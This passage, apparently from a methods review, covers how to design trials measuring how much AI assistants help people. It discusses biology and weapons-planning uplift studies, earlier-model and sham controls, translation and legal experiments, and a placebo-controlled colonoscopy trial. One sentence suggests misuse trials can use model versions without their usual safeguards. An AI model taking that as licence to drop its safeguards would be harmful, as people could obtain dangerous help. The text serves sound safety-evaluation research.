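But difficult manual work does not by itself lower the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's. Suppose that people must know what to do in order to succeed in a laboratory, and that 30% of those who know succeed. If AI raises the share who know from 5% to 17.5%, the success rate rises from 1.5% to 5.25%, and both ratios are 3.5. The ratio of success rates falls only if AI gives people a smaller advantage in knowledge or makes them worse at the manual work. For example, if eight weeks of searching and practice teach 60% of the control group and 75% of the AI group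 what to do, the ratio is 1.25.

Active Site's control group had eight weeks to learn from videos and their own failures, while most of Zhang and colleagues' problems had a 90-minute limit. But more time might not have closed the gap on the test questions, since the control group's scores hardly improved from one checkpoint to the next.

The result of Zhang and colleagues' longest task supports the idea that AI helped mainly by providing knowledge that was hard to find. The researchers gave both groups the scientific paper they needed for this task. The AI group scored 0.53 and the control group 0.58, a difference that was not significant. The researchers suggest that providing the paper changed the task from searching to reading. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions, and only about 15 people did the task, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

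In one trial, mid-2025 models greatly improved novices' answers to difficult biology questions. In another, they had an uncertain and probably modest effect on novices' laboratory work. Neither result is a good estimate of what newer models can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Creating a plan with AI or revising one

An attacker might use AI from the start, or might already have a plan and ask AI to improve it. Gupta and colleagues designed a study for Amazon to separate these uses. Participants had no expertise in the relevant science but had some basic education in it, except in the nuclear part of the study, which had no minimum education requirement. They wrote plans for fictional attacks under one of three arrangements.

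| Group | Day 1, six hours | Day 2, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| A (crossover) | Wrote a plan with web search | Revised the plan with AI |
| B (control only) | Wrote a plan with web search | Did not take part |
| C (AI only) | Wrote a plan with AI | Did not take part |

Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Staff helped to keep this secret by removing phrases in which participants mentioned the model. The two effects were:

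effect of creating with AI = group C − groups A and B on day 1

effect of revising with AI = group A on day 2 − group A on day 1

The number of participants is unclear. Gupta and colleagues report "527 usable red teams" in one place and 527 participants in another, and their group sizes add up to 531. The difference between teams and participants matters because several people working on one plan provide only one independent result. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomized trial in their comparison table, but when describing group assignment they mention only an attempt to balance earlier experience with language models. They also write that the control groups got a search engine "instead" of the model, which leaves open whether the AI groups could search as well. If the AI groups could not, the study measured the effect of replacing search with the model rather than adding the model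 to search.

The comparison for creating a plan is sound if the groups were alike at the start, since everybody had one six-hour day. The comparison for revising has a serious weakness. Between their first and second scores, the people in group A gained access to AI, but they also had four more hours, a chance to rethink the plan, and practice at the exercise. The difference between the scores combines all of these:

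change from day 1 to day 2 = effect of AI + effect of extra time + effect of practice

A statistical test on the two scores can show that the plans improved, but not why. To find out, the study needed people who revised their plans on day 2 with search alone. Suppose that plans averaged 40 points on day 1, and that revision raised them to 52 with AI and to 47 with search. The effect of AI on revision would be 5 points, but the before-and-after comparison would show 12. Amazon could have created a search-only group without extra sessions by giving AI to only half of group A on day 2, though this would have made the groups smaller.

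The published ratings suggest that extra time may have helped people with practical planning but not with the science. Group C's plans and group A's revised plans both involved AI, but group A had ten hours in total and group C had six. Experts in terrorism and security, who judged the practical side, gave the revised plans a higher average chance of reaching the point of use in three of the four weapon categories, by 7 to 11 percentage points, with no difference in the nuclear category. The scientific experts rated the two sets of plans nearly equally in three categories and rated the revised plans 11 points lower in the radiological one. This evidence is indirect, because the groups also got AI at different times, and people who started without it may have been reluctant to abandon their first idea.

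Amazon's rule for declaring material uplift limits how much extra time could distort the conclusion. On at least one measure, AI had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, both in creating plans and in revising them. Extra time could make the revision half of the rule easier to pass, but it could not help group C. Only the radiological category met the rule, and Gupta and colleagues report a significant gain there for plans created with AI, so extra time can't fully explain that finding. In the chemical category, the only gain was in the practical side of revised plans, and four more hours with a search engine might have produced the same improvement.

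## Using an earlier or weaker model as the control condition

Control participants in Active Site's laboratory trial knew that they were working without AI. Researchers can avoid this by giving everybody an AI assistant and varying only the model behind it. Both groups then learn the same unfamiliar interface and have the novelty of an assistant, and nobody feels left out. The difference between the groups measures the value of a more capable model to people who already have an assistant, which is 8 points for the company's analysts.

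To show whether AI helps at all, such a trial also needs a group without AI, and all the trials described below included one.

### Making two models look like one assistant

An earlier-model arm is the easiest active control to blind, because both groups receive a chatbot that really works. To keep participants from knowing which model they have, researchers should:

1. Put both models behind the same website, with the same buttons and the same tools, such as file uploads.
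2. Replace the models' names with a neutral one, and instruct both models not to identify themselves, since participants may ask.
3. Request a fixed, dated version of each model, so that an update by the provider does not change the comparison halfway through.
4. Use the same system prompt, which is the set of hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.
5. Set the same maximum length for replies, high enough that neither model often reaches it.
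6. Measure both models' response times in a pilot and delay the faster one's replies to match.

Staff who help participants should not know the assignments either. None of this requires deception, because the consent form can truthfully say that each person will get one of several AI assistants.

Researchers comparing the content of the answers should match everything else they can between the two models. Researchers measuring how much an upgrade helps should hide the models' names but let each run at its own speed and with the instructions that work best for it, since a system prompt written for one model may work poorly with the other.

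### How participants can still tell the models apart

Participants can easily notice differences in speed between models. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers solved short coding tasks in a web-based editor, with no AI or with one of seven models. Some models answered questions in a chat window and others suggested code as people typed. CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply in chat, while two other models took about 5. In a survey afterwards, six people complained about CodeLlama-34b's speed, compared with one or two for each of the others.

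The delay had no significant effect on performance. This is plausible because chat users sent only about nine messages each, so five extra seconds per reply would have taken up less than a minute of a 35-minute session. But a participant who knows that newer models tend to be slower, or faster, could still use the delay to guess which group they are in.

Writing style can also reveal the model, since people who use chatbots every day may recognize one by its headings, bullet points or tone. Instructing both models to answer in plain paragraphs would reduce this, though it could make some answers less useful. Refusals are harder to deal with, because if only one model declines certain requests, a refusal both hints at which model the participant has and removes some of the help. Researchers can choose tasks that neither model refuses or, in a misuse trial, obtain versions of both models without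 the usual safeguards.

The quality of the answers is a clue to which model a participant has, and researchers cannot remove it without removing the effect they want to measure. A participant who gets three wrong answers in a row may well conclude that she has the weaker model. The problem is worse when each participant tries several models, because she can then compare them.

### When the provider withdraws the older model

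Suppose the company plans to enrol 400 analysts, and the provider withdraws the earlier model after 240 have taken part. If the researchers assigned people in small balanced batches, about 120 will have used each model. They should stop enrolling in both groups and analyze those 240 people. The confidence interval will be about 29% wider than planned (√(400 ÷ 240) ≈ 1.29), but the comparison will still be fair.

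Continuing to enroll participants only in the new-model group would be a mistake, because people who join later may differ from those who joined earlier. Mozannar and colleagues had a milder form of this problem. They added a GPT-4o group after OpenAI released that model, so the comparison between it and the other groups is not randomized.

The researchers could instead switch the control group to a different older model. That would begin a second trial, and they should compare its control group only with people who got the new model during the same period. They should report the estimates from the two trials separately.

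It is better to prevent the problem by asking the provider about retirement dates before enrolment starts. Researchers can also use an open-weight model, which they can download and run on their own computers for as long as they like.

### Thirteen models for 300 translators

With more than two models, researchers can estimate a dose-response curve, which describes how the outcome changes as some input increases. The economist Ali Merali has run two experiments in which that input was training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

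*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) recruited 300 professional translators from online freelancing sites for its first experiment, to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each participant did one task without AI, to measure skill, and then five more, for 1,800 tasks in total. Under the registered plan (Merali, 2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*), a computer would randomly assign each of the five later tasks to one of 14 conditions: 13 different models and no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation from 1 to 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned the participant a $2 bonus.

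Translators took an average of 601 seconds per task without AI and 414 seconds with it, across all 13 models. Among those who had AI, each tenfold increase in the model's training compute was associated with 51 seconds less work per task, or 12.3% of the average time with AI, and with grades 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations) higher. An analysis using the logarithm of time gives a smaller saving of about 9%.

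The fitted lines also show how the choice of comparator would have changed the result. The table compares a typical model in the experiment against no AI and against a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

| Control condition | Time saved with the typical model | Gain in grade |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 187 seconds | 0.20 points |
| Model with a tenth of the compute | 51 seconds | 0.25 points |

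With the weaker model as the control, the time saving falls by almost three quarters, but the gain in grade is about the same. Weak models apparently helped translators work faster without improving their translations. A weaker model can therefore be close to the new model on one outcome and close to no tool on another.

Merali estimates that a model about as large as the one in Noy and Zhang's experiment would provide 72.8% of the gain from the largest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trial that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller model as the control would therefore detect only about 27% of Sonnet's gain over no AI.

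Translators who had been slower than the median on the first task saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved 4.9%. A trial that compares two models using only fast, experienced workers could easily miss a substantial difference for other workers.

The translators switched models between tasks and did a practice task with each one, so they had a chance to compare them. Merali does not report whether they could see the models' names.

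### How many models a dose-response curve needs

Testing two models is enough to estimate the difference between them, but fitting a curve takes at least three, because a straight line passes exactly through any two points. With three models, researchers can check whether the benefit levels off.

More models are useful for another reason. A model can be unusually good or bad for its training compute, for instance because its developers trained it on many translations. Suppose that x is the logarithm (base 10) of each model's compute, n is the number of people using each model, s is the standard deviation of individual times, and q is the typical amount by which a model departs from the general trend. The standard error of the slope is then roughly

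√[(q² + s² ÷ n) ÷ sum of (x − average x)²]

Recruiting more people reduces s² ÷ n but leaves q² unchanged. The error that comes from q can be reduced only by using more models, or models that span a wider range of compute.

The table applies this to an invented trial with 600 people, in which individual times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The models are evenly spaced over a hundredfold range of compute. The last two columns give the standard error of the time saved per tenfold increase in compute.

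| Models | People per model | If models follow the trend exactly | If models typically depart from it by 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.41 minutes | 1.47 minutes |
| 3 | 200 | 0.50 minutes | 1.50 minutes |
| 5 | 120 | 0.58 minutes | 1.39 minutes |
| 13 | about 46 | 0.65 minutes | 1.10 minutes |

Thirteen small groups, each using a different model, estimate the general trend better than two large ones, because real models surely depart from the trend to some extent. If every model followed it exactly, testing only the weakest and the strongest would be most efficient. There is no firm minimum number of models, but a curve based on fewer than about five depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

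An analysis that ignores these departures will also understate the uncertainty. With 13 models, it would give a standard error of 0.65 minutes instead of 1.10. The smaller figure is right for conclusions about those 13 models, but too small for a prediction about the next one.

### What else changes between models

Researchers can randomize which model each person gets, but not the models' properties. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a post on the online forum LessWrong about Merali's second experiment, describes training compute as "randomized between participants". The experiment randomized the models, and each came with its own compute, training data, fine-tuning, release date, speed and style. If models with more compute also tend to have better data, a curve of results against compute includes the effect of the data.

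One solution is to use models of different sizes that the same developer trained in much the same way. Another is to include models with similar compute but different release dates, so that researchers can separate the effects of compute and release date. Models of different sizes may still differ in speed, as two sizes of CodeLlama did in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues.

### Compute or other progress?

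The second experiment, reported in a new paper also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), addressed this confounding. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did a task from their profession that took about 26 minutes, on a website built for the study. Each worked with one of 13 models or without AI. What appears to be the registration for this experiment describes a considerably different design, with 250 people in five professions and 16 models.

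Each year of progress in models reduced the time per task by about 8%. Merali splits this into a part due to more compute and a part due to everything else:

- The total reduction is 8.3% a year.
- A tenfold increase in compute reduces time by about 6%. Compute grew about sixfold a year, which gives a reduction of 4.8% a year.
- The remaining 3.5% a year is attributed to better algorithms, including architecture and software.

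The abstract attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to algorithms, while the discussion gives 58% and 42%, which fits the published figures better (4.8 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 58%). The difference hardly matters, because the evidence is too weak to support any particular split. The effect of compute was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31), and its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 16% less time to 6% more for each tenfold increase in compute. The results are therefore consistent with compute explaining all of the yearly gain or none of it.

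The yearly figure has a different problem. Merali measured each model's age in months since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and counted people without AI, who supplied about a third of the observations, as month zero. Suppose that every AI user had the same model, released 20 months after ChatGPT, and took 15% less time than people without AI. A line drawn from the control group at month zero to the AI users at month 20 would show time falling by about 9% a year, even though the trial couldn't measure progress between models. In the experiment, AI users took roughly 9% less time than the control group after adjustment for the task, so this coding could account for part of the 8% yearly figure. Researchers should estimate progress among AI users alone and report the comparison with no AI separately.

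### Analytical and agentic tasks

Merali also compared analytical tasks, such as interpreting a test of a website's design, with "agentic" tasks that required several steps and outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet. AI raised earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by $1.58 on analytical tasks and $0.34 on agentic ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.043).

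Average earnings per minute can be a misleading measure of time saved because a few very fast workers strongly affect the average. If two people each take 30 minutes to earn $15, they average $0.50 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 55, the average is $1.64, although their total time is unchanged. In this experiment, AI saved about 171 seconds on analytical tasks and 105 on agentic ones, but the difference was not significant.

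There is even less evidence that newer models improve more slowly on agentic tasks. In the main analysis, task time falls by 10.7% a year on analytical tasks and 4.8% on agentic ones, but both figures are about 10% after adjustment for participants' backgrounds. The assistants were text chatbots with limited access to tools. As Merali acknowledges, providers already offered much more capable agents, so the results on agentic tasks are weak evidence about those products.

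### When a better model does not produce better work

A model's test scores are a poor substitute for a trial with people. On the analytical tasks in Merali's second experiment, work produced by models alone improved by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged over 6. People who used the models averaged about 4.3, whichever model they had. They improved the output of weak models and made the output of strong ones worse. Merali suggests that people bring the work closer to their own standard. They may also have left out parts of the task when they asked for help, which would limit what a strong model could produce.

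The translators' grades, by contrast, rose with compute. A translator can paste a whole paragraph into the chatbot and hand in the output, which leaves fewer chances to lose quality.

A 2024 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues found a similar gap between models' test scores and programmers' results. The larger CodeLlama chat model scored 19% higher than the smaller one on HumanEval, a standard coding test, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8.3% faster (interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster). Since each group had only about 25 to 35 people and the intervals overlap widely, it is too early to conclude that gains level off as models improve.

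Compared with no AI, GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds on tasks that took an average of 400 seconds. The smaller CodeLlama did not save any time. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because the session was short.

Participants worked faster with the larger CodeLlama model but rated it less helpful than the smaller one (3.3 versus 4.19 out of 10). A trial that only asked people how useful their assistant was would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

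### Two legal tools that differ in more than the model

When the two AI conditions are commercial products, it is difficult to say what caused a difference between them. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two tools on law students in autumn 2024. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The other, Vincent AI from the legal research company vLex, looks up legal sources and supplies ready-made prompts. The 127 students each did two tasks with each tool and two without AI (Michigan Law, 2025).

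LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the working paper's results. Both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six tasks faster, by 12% to 28% with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. The published article reports gains in productivity (quality divided by time) of 50% to 130% on five tasks. Students reported their own times, so the speed and productivity figures depend on how accurately they kept track.

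Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, such as invented legal sources, and work done with Vincent AI contained 3. If the tools were equally prone to hallucination and each hallucination was independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. This is suggestive but not firm evidence that Vincent AI's ability to look up sources reduced hallucinations.

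*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (AEA RCT Registry, 2024) aimed to measure how much specialized software adds to a language model. But one group used Vincent AI, which vLex had built on GPT-4o, and another used o1-preview, so a difference in their work could come from either the software or the model. To separate these effects, a trial would need at least a group with plain GPT-4o. Comparing that group with the Vincent AI group would measure the effect of the legal software, and comparing it with the o1-preview group would measure the effect of the different model.

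The order of the conditions is another problem. The three groups of students started at different points but followed the same cycle: no AI, Vincent AI, o1-preview, then no AI again. After the first task, students always used o1-preview right after Vincent AI, and Vincent AI right after working alone. If practice with one chatbot makes people better at using the next, part of o1-preview's apparent benefit would come from that practice. Splitting the students into six groups, with three following the cycle in reverse, would have balanced the order without requiring more students.

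These results can be compared only indirectly with those of an earlier trial, because no student was randomly assigned between GPT-4 and o1-preview. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The later tools may well be better, but the two trials also used different tasks, a limitation noted in the registration.

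## Building a sham assistant

Trials with an earlier model can keep participants from knowing which assistant they have, but both assistants give real help, so these trials can't show how much of AI's benefit comes from people's belief that they are using AI. For that, researchers need a sham assistant. Drug trials use shams routinely, but trials of computer systems seldom do. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) searched a large library of computing research for user studies that dealt with placebos and found 27 relevant papers, only four of which compared a working system with a sham.

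### Placebo studies and placebo-controlled studies

Kosch and colleagues distinguish two designs with confusingly similar names. In a placebo study, researchers compare a sham with no AI. In a placebo-controlled study, they compare real AI with a sham. The two designs estimate different effects:

effect of belief = μ(sham) − μ(no tool)

effect of real help = μ(new) − μ(sham)

In the earlier example of the company's analysts, these are the 3 points and the 27 points. A placebo study provides no evidence about whether an AI product works, because nobody in it uses one. A placebo-controlled study can't measure the effect of belief, because both groups believe they may have AI.

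### Word puzzles with an imaginary AI

Kosch and colleagues ran two placebo studies online. In the first, people unscrambled letters to spell English words, with 45 seconds for each word. The researchers told one group that an AI would watch them through their webcams, estimate their stress, and adjust the difficulty of the puzzles. They told another group that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and told a control group that nothing would be adjusted. In fact, everybody got the same 20 puzzles in random order. The analysis covered 255 people.

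People who thought the puzzles responded to their mistakes gave higher ratings than the control group, both for how well they expected to do and for how well they thought they had done. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Neither story changed how many puzzles people solved. The success rate was 71.1% with the mistake-based sham, 67.6% with the webcam sham and 70.6% in the control group. Workload ratings were also about the same.

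In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly switched on and 40 without it. Half of the people recruited started with the sham. To make the story more convincing, the researchers had participants solve five puzzles to "calibrate" the AI. On average, people expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3, but afterwards they rated their performance higher with the AI.

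Kosch and colleagues conclude that the sham affected people's judgments but not their performance. A Bayesian analysis favored no difference in performance by 7.7 to 1. But the experiment was less sensitive than they had planned. They had assumed that the difference between a person's two scores would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, but the published test result implies about 25. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 5 points worse with the sham to 6 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 points, like the one in the invented example.

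People who expected more from the AI tended to perform better with it (a correlation of 0.28). This is weak evidence that high expectations improve performance, because the researchers did not randomly assign expectations. Someone who had the AI in the second half might have both expected to do better and done better because she had practiced.

### When a bad description doesn't lower expectations

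If belief biases a trial, one remedy is to describe the AI less favorably. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tested this remedy in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023). They attached electrodes to people's fingers and said that an AI would use the readings to adjust the pace of a task. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. Each person did 200 trials with the sham AI supposedly active and 200 with it supposedly inactive.

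The researchers told 31 participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and reduced their stress. They told the other 33 that it had worsened performance and increased stress, and that it was unreliable and risky. Both groups expected to do better with the AI and still thought it was effective after using it. An online replication with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not change expectations.

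Participants also performed slightly better when they thought the AI was on, whichever description they had read. Kloft and colleagues call this improvement "descriptive", so the raw averages are only suggestive. They base their stronger claim on a statistical model of decision-making, in which participants gathered information faster with the sham. The effect on performance is less certain because the replication is evidence only about expectations.

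Researchers building a sham probably don't need to exaggerate its abilities, since even an unflattering description left expectations high. The choice of outcome matters more, because an open comparison that relies on people's ratings of their own work is likely to exaggerate AI's benefit, while one that counts correct answers seems less vulnerable. But in all these experiments the imaginary AI was only supposed to adjust the task, and belief in it could affect performance much more when people expect a chatbot to supply the answer.

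### A sham polyp detector

One of the best-known placebo-controlled trials of AI was in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection systems analyze the video and alert the doctor to possible growths. Doctors usually know whether the system is on, which may make them search more or less carefully.

*Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the CADe-DB trial, which randomly assigned patients at a Chinese hospital to a real detection system or a sham. AusDoc's *AI beats gastroenterologists in adenoma detection* identifies the real system as EndoScreener. Neither the patients nor the doctors examining them knew which system was in use. The system's output appeared on a second monitor visible only to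 an observer, who reported the alerts to the doctor.

A sham detector has to raise alerts to be convincing, because doctors would soon suspect one that stayed silent. Real detectors often mark harmless features. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, Maas, Rath and colleagues (2024) counted a median of two false alarms per colonoscopy with another system, most often caused by folds in the bowel wall. A sham could mark folds at a similar rate. It could also mark growths that the doctor has already found, which would make it look competent without helping. Doctors found no adenoma in about two thirds of Wang and colleagues' patients, so in most examinations they had few chances to notice that a system was missing adenomas.

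Doctors found at least one adenoma in 165 of 484 patients with the real system (34.1%) and 132 of 478 with the sham (27.6%). The difference is 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 12.3). The published odds ratio of 1.36 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.23 (interval 1.02 to 1.49). The analysis excluded 24 patients from each group after random assignment, which is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much.

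An observer who watches every alert may work out which system is running, and could then reveal it by sounding confident or doubtful. The doctors could also guess which system it is if an alert leads them to a growth they had missed. Even with perfect blinding, doctors who know that the system might be a sham may trust it less than they would in ordinary practice.

### Why the gap from open-label trials is not a placebo effect

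In an open-label trial, everybody knows who has the AI. Subtracting Wang and colleagues' result from the average result of such trials doesn't give a sound estimate of the effect of belief, for reasons shown in the table. The figures for the other EndoScreener trials come from adding up the patient counts in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026). The two larger sets are earlier meta-analyses, mostly of open-label trials, which *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) summarizes.

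| Trials | Patients with an adenoma found, control group | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (sham control) | 27.6% | 34.1% | 6.5 points | 1.23 |
| Four other EndoScreener trials | 25.1% | 30.1% | 5.0 points | 1.20 |
| 21 trials, pooled in 2023 | 35.9% | 44.0% | 8.1 points | 1.24 |
| 44 trials, pooled in 2024 | 36.7% | 44.7% | 8.0 points | 1.21 |

The sham-controlled trial found a gain 1.5 points smaller than the 44 trials did, but the risk ratios are almost the same because Wang and colleagues' control group had a lower detection rate. Multiplying that group's 27.6% by the pooled ratio of 1.21 gives a gain of 5.8 points, slightly less than the trial found. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on the scale. The trials of the same device show no sign of a gap on either scale.

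The trials also differ in many ways besides blinding. Spadaccini and colleagues attribute much of the variation in results to differences in the control groups' detection rates and in how long doctors spent on the examination. In the 48 trials that Shinozaki and colleagues list, the control group's detection rate ranges from 8% to 80%. Even among open-label trials, the gain from AI varies by far more than 1.5 points. Maas and colleagues found detection rates of 38.4% with AI and 37.7% without it, while a 2020 trial by Repici and colleagues found 54.8% and 40.4%. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a review, lists possible psychological bias as a limitation of Repici's trial, but the type of patient, the device and the doctors' skill could also have contributed to its large gain.

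Doctors' knowledge of the AI can also bias an open-label trial in either direction. MDedge's *AI based CADe outperforms high definition white light colonoscopy* reports one unblinded trial's caveat that doctors might have performed differently because they were being observed, or might have come to rely too much on the system. If extra effort and overreliance cancelled out, an open-label trial and a sham-controlled one would agree even though the doctors' beliefs affected their performance. The gastroenterologist Aasma Shaukat told MDedge that researchers often don't know what the doctors thought of the tool.

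Spadaccini and colleagues describe another blinded study, by Sinonquel and colleagues, in which doctors worked without seeing the AI while a second observer used it to look for anything they had missed. The AI raised the detection rate by only 1.1 points. Subtracting this from the pooled gain of 8.0 points would give a "placebo effect" of 6.9 points, while the same subtraction using Wang and colleagues' trial would give 1.5. The subtraction can mislead because the designs differ in how the AI's findings reach the doctor and in what they measure, so neither figure isolates the effect of belief.

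To measure the effect of belief, researchers should randomly assign patients within one trial to real AI, a sham, or an examination that the doctor knows is done without AI. They could then compare the sham with the openly unassisted examination in the same hospitals and with the same doctors.

### Why a chatbot is harder to fake

Many researchers consider blinding impossible even in colonoscopy. *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia* gives the tool's interactivity as the reason for not blinding doctors, and *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* gives a similar reason. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by routing the alerts through an observer.

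A sham can work for alerts because an alert contains little information and only directs the doctor's attention to a spot. If nothing is there, she has seen a false alarm, which real systems also produce, and she usually doesn't learn about growths that both she and the system missed. The sham in the word puzzles was similarly hard to detect because participants could not know how difficult the next puzzle would have been without the AI.

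A participant can easily test a chatbot's answers by comparing them with what she knows, running the code they contain, or asking a follow-up question. Suppose that a sham gives plausible but useless answers, and that she has a 20% chance of noticing a problem with each one. After ten answers, she has an 89% chance of having noticed at least one problem (1 − 0.8¹⁰). One bad answer won't convince her that the chatbot is fake, because real chatbots make mistakes too. Several probably will, so the people who use the sham most will tend to find out first.

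Wrong answers from a sham assistant can make people perform worse than they would with no tool. The comparator would then be a degraded assistant rather than a sham.

Researchers could make a sham easier to disguise by limiting it to one short hint per task, with no follow-up questions. But they would have to limit the real assistant in the same way, so the trial would no longer test a chatbot as people normally use it.

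### Unrelated conversations and generic advice

A chatbot that discusses an unrelated topic can serve as a partial substitute for a sham assistant. Costello and colleagues gave their control group such a chatbot in experiments on whether talking to an AI can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Both groups therefore experienced the novelty of the chatbot and spent time typing to it and reading its replies.

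This works best when the outcome is an attitude, because participants in the control group may not realize that they lack anything. It works poorly for a task with a right answer. An analyst whose chatbot will discuss only pets knows that it can't help with her data problem, so she has no more reason to expect success than someone with no tool. She may do worse if the conversation uses up some of her hour. Researchers can prevent this by scheduling the conversation before the task, but it still won't raise her expectations.

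A sham assistant is more believable if it gives generic advice. Researchers can instruct a language model to answer every question with true but general suggestions, such as dividing the problem into parts and checking the units. They need to test this assistant thoroughly, since a participant who keeps asking may persuade it to give a specific answer. Its replies may also frustrate participants, which would affect the comparison.

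General suggestions can help people a little, so the generic chatbot is not quite a sham. A pilot study can measure this effect by giving some people the same suggestions on a printed sheet and others nothing. Suppose that 40% of analysts succeed with nothing, 42% with the sheet and 43% with the chatbot. The advice would account for about 2 of the 3 extra points, leaving 1 for belief and any other differences between reading a sheet and using a chatbot.

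### Crossing what people are told with what they get

A two-by-two design separates the effect of belief from the effect of real help more completely. Researchers randomize both what they tell participants about the AI and whether participants get its help, which produces four groups. Medical researchers call this a balanced placebo design. The table continues the invented example and adds one figure for analysts who get the model's help without knowing that it comes from AI.

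| | Gets the model's help | Gets no real help |
|---|---|---|
| Told that AI is helping | 70% | 43% |
| Told that no AI is involved | 64% | 40% |

Belief adds 3 points when there is no real help (43 − 40) and 6 points when there is (70 − 64), probably because people make better use of good advice when they trust its source. The model's help adds 27 points for people who believe they have AI help and 24 for people who don't. How much of the 30-point gain is due to belief therefore depends on whether belief's effect is measured with or without real help. A trial with only a sham and a real assistant would estimate the 27 points but miss this interaction.

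Most existing studies include only part of the design. Kosch and colleagues' experiments correspond to the right-hand column, where nobody gets real help. Kosch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Spiel and colleagues that corresponds to the left-hand column, in which the speed of a Tetris game really adapted to the players, but the researchers told only one group about it. The speed of the falling pieces differed between the groups, which suggests that knowing about the adaptation changed how people played.

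The hardest group to create is the one that gets AI help without knowing it, unless the AI works in the background, for example by adjusting a game's difficulty or reordering search results. With a chatbot, researchers can prepare answers to a fixed set of questions, which rules out conversation, and present them either as AI output or as notes from a handbook. Participants given the notes still know they have help, so this version tests the effect of beliefs about where the help comes from.

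The design needs a large sample to detect the interaction. With four equal groups, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. Here the interaction is 3 points, while the average effect of the model's help is 25.5 points.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Researchers can use a sham without lying if the consent form says that each participant will get either a working assistant or an imitation. This resembles the usual practice in drug trials. But participants will then trust the assistant less than an ordinary user would, and some will spend their time trying to find out which version they have, which may take only a few questions with a chatbot.

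Kosch and colleagues and Kloft and colleagues instead told participants that an AI was present when there was none. This produces stronger expectations but requires more safeguards. Both teams explained the deception afterwards. Kosch and colleagues also had approval from ethics boards, let people withdraw their data, and recorded nothing from the webcams. Kloft and colleagues asked for consent again and asked participants whether they had believed the story.

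Letting people withdraw their data can bias the result if those who had the sham are angrier about the deception than those who had the real assistant, so researchers should report how many people withdrew from each group. The main analysis should include participants who saw through the sham, because removing them would bias the comparison in the same way as removing control participants who cheat.

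Researchers can't tell participants about the sham until they have completed every test and questionnaire, including any follow-up. A delay of several weeks may be harmless after a word puzzle, but not after medical advice. In Wang and colleagues' trial, a doctor still performed a colonoscopy on each patient in the sham group, and the team reported no complications in either group. But somebody who asks a sham chatbot about her own chest pain might put off getting real care. Researchers who want a sham in a health trial should use descriptions of invented patients, as Bean and colleagues did in their trial of medical chatbots, and should correct any misleading advice before participants leave.

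## Using deliberately degraded assistants

A degraded assistant, unlike a sham, usually still gives some real help. Comparing it with the intact assistant measures how much the quality of people's work depends on the quality of the advice. If the work barely gets worse, people are either catching the assistant's mistakes or ignoring its advice. If the work gets worse by about as much as the advice does, they are passing the mistakes on.

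When the assistant and its users do the same tasks, researchers can express the result as a share:

share passed on = fall in users' accuracy ÷ fall in assistant's accuracy

Suppose researchers lower an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and its users' accuracy falls from 85% to 75% as a result. The 20-point drop in the assistant's accuracy has lowered the users' accuracy by half as much, or 10 points.

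### Ways to weaken an assistant

Researchers can change the assistant itself in several ways:

- They can insert errors into particular answers, for example by replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.
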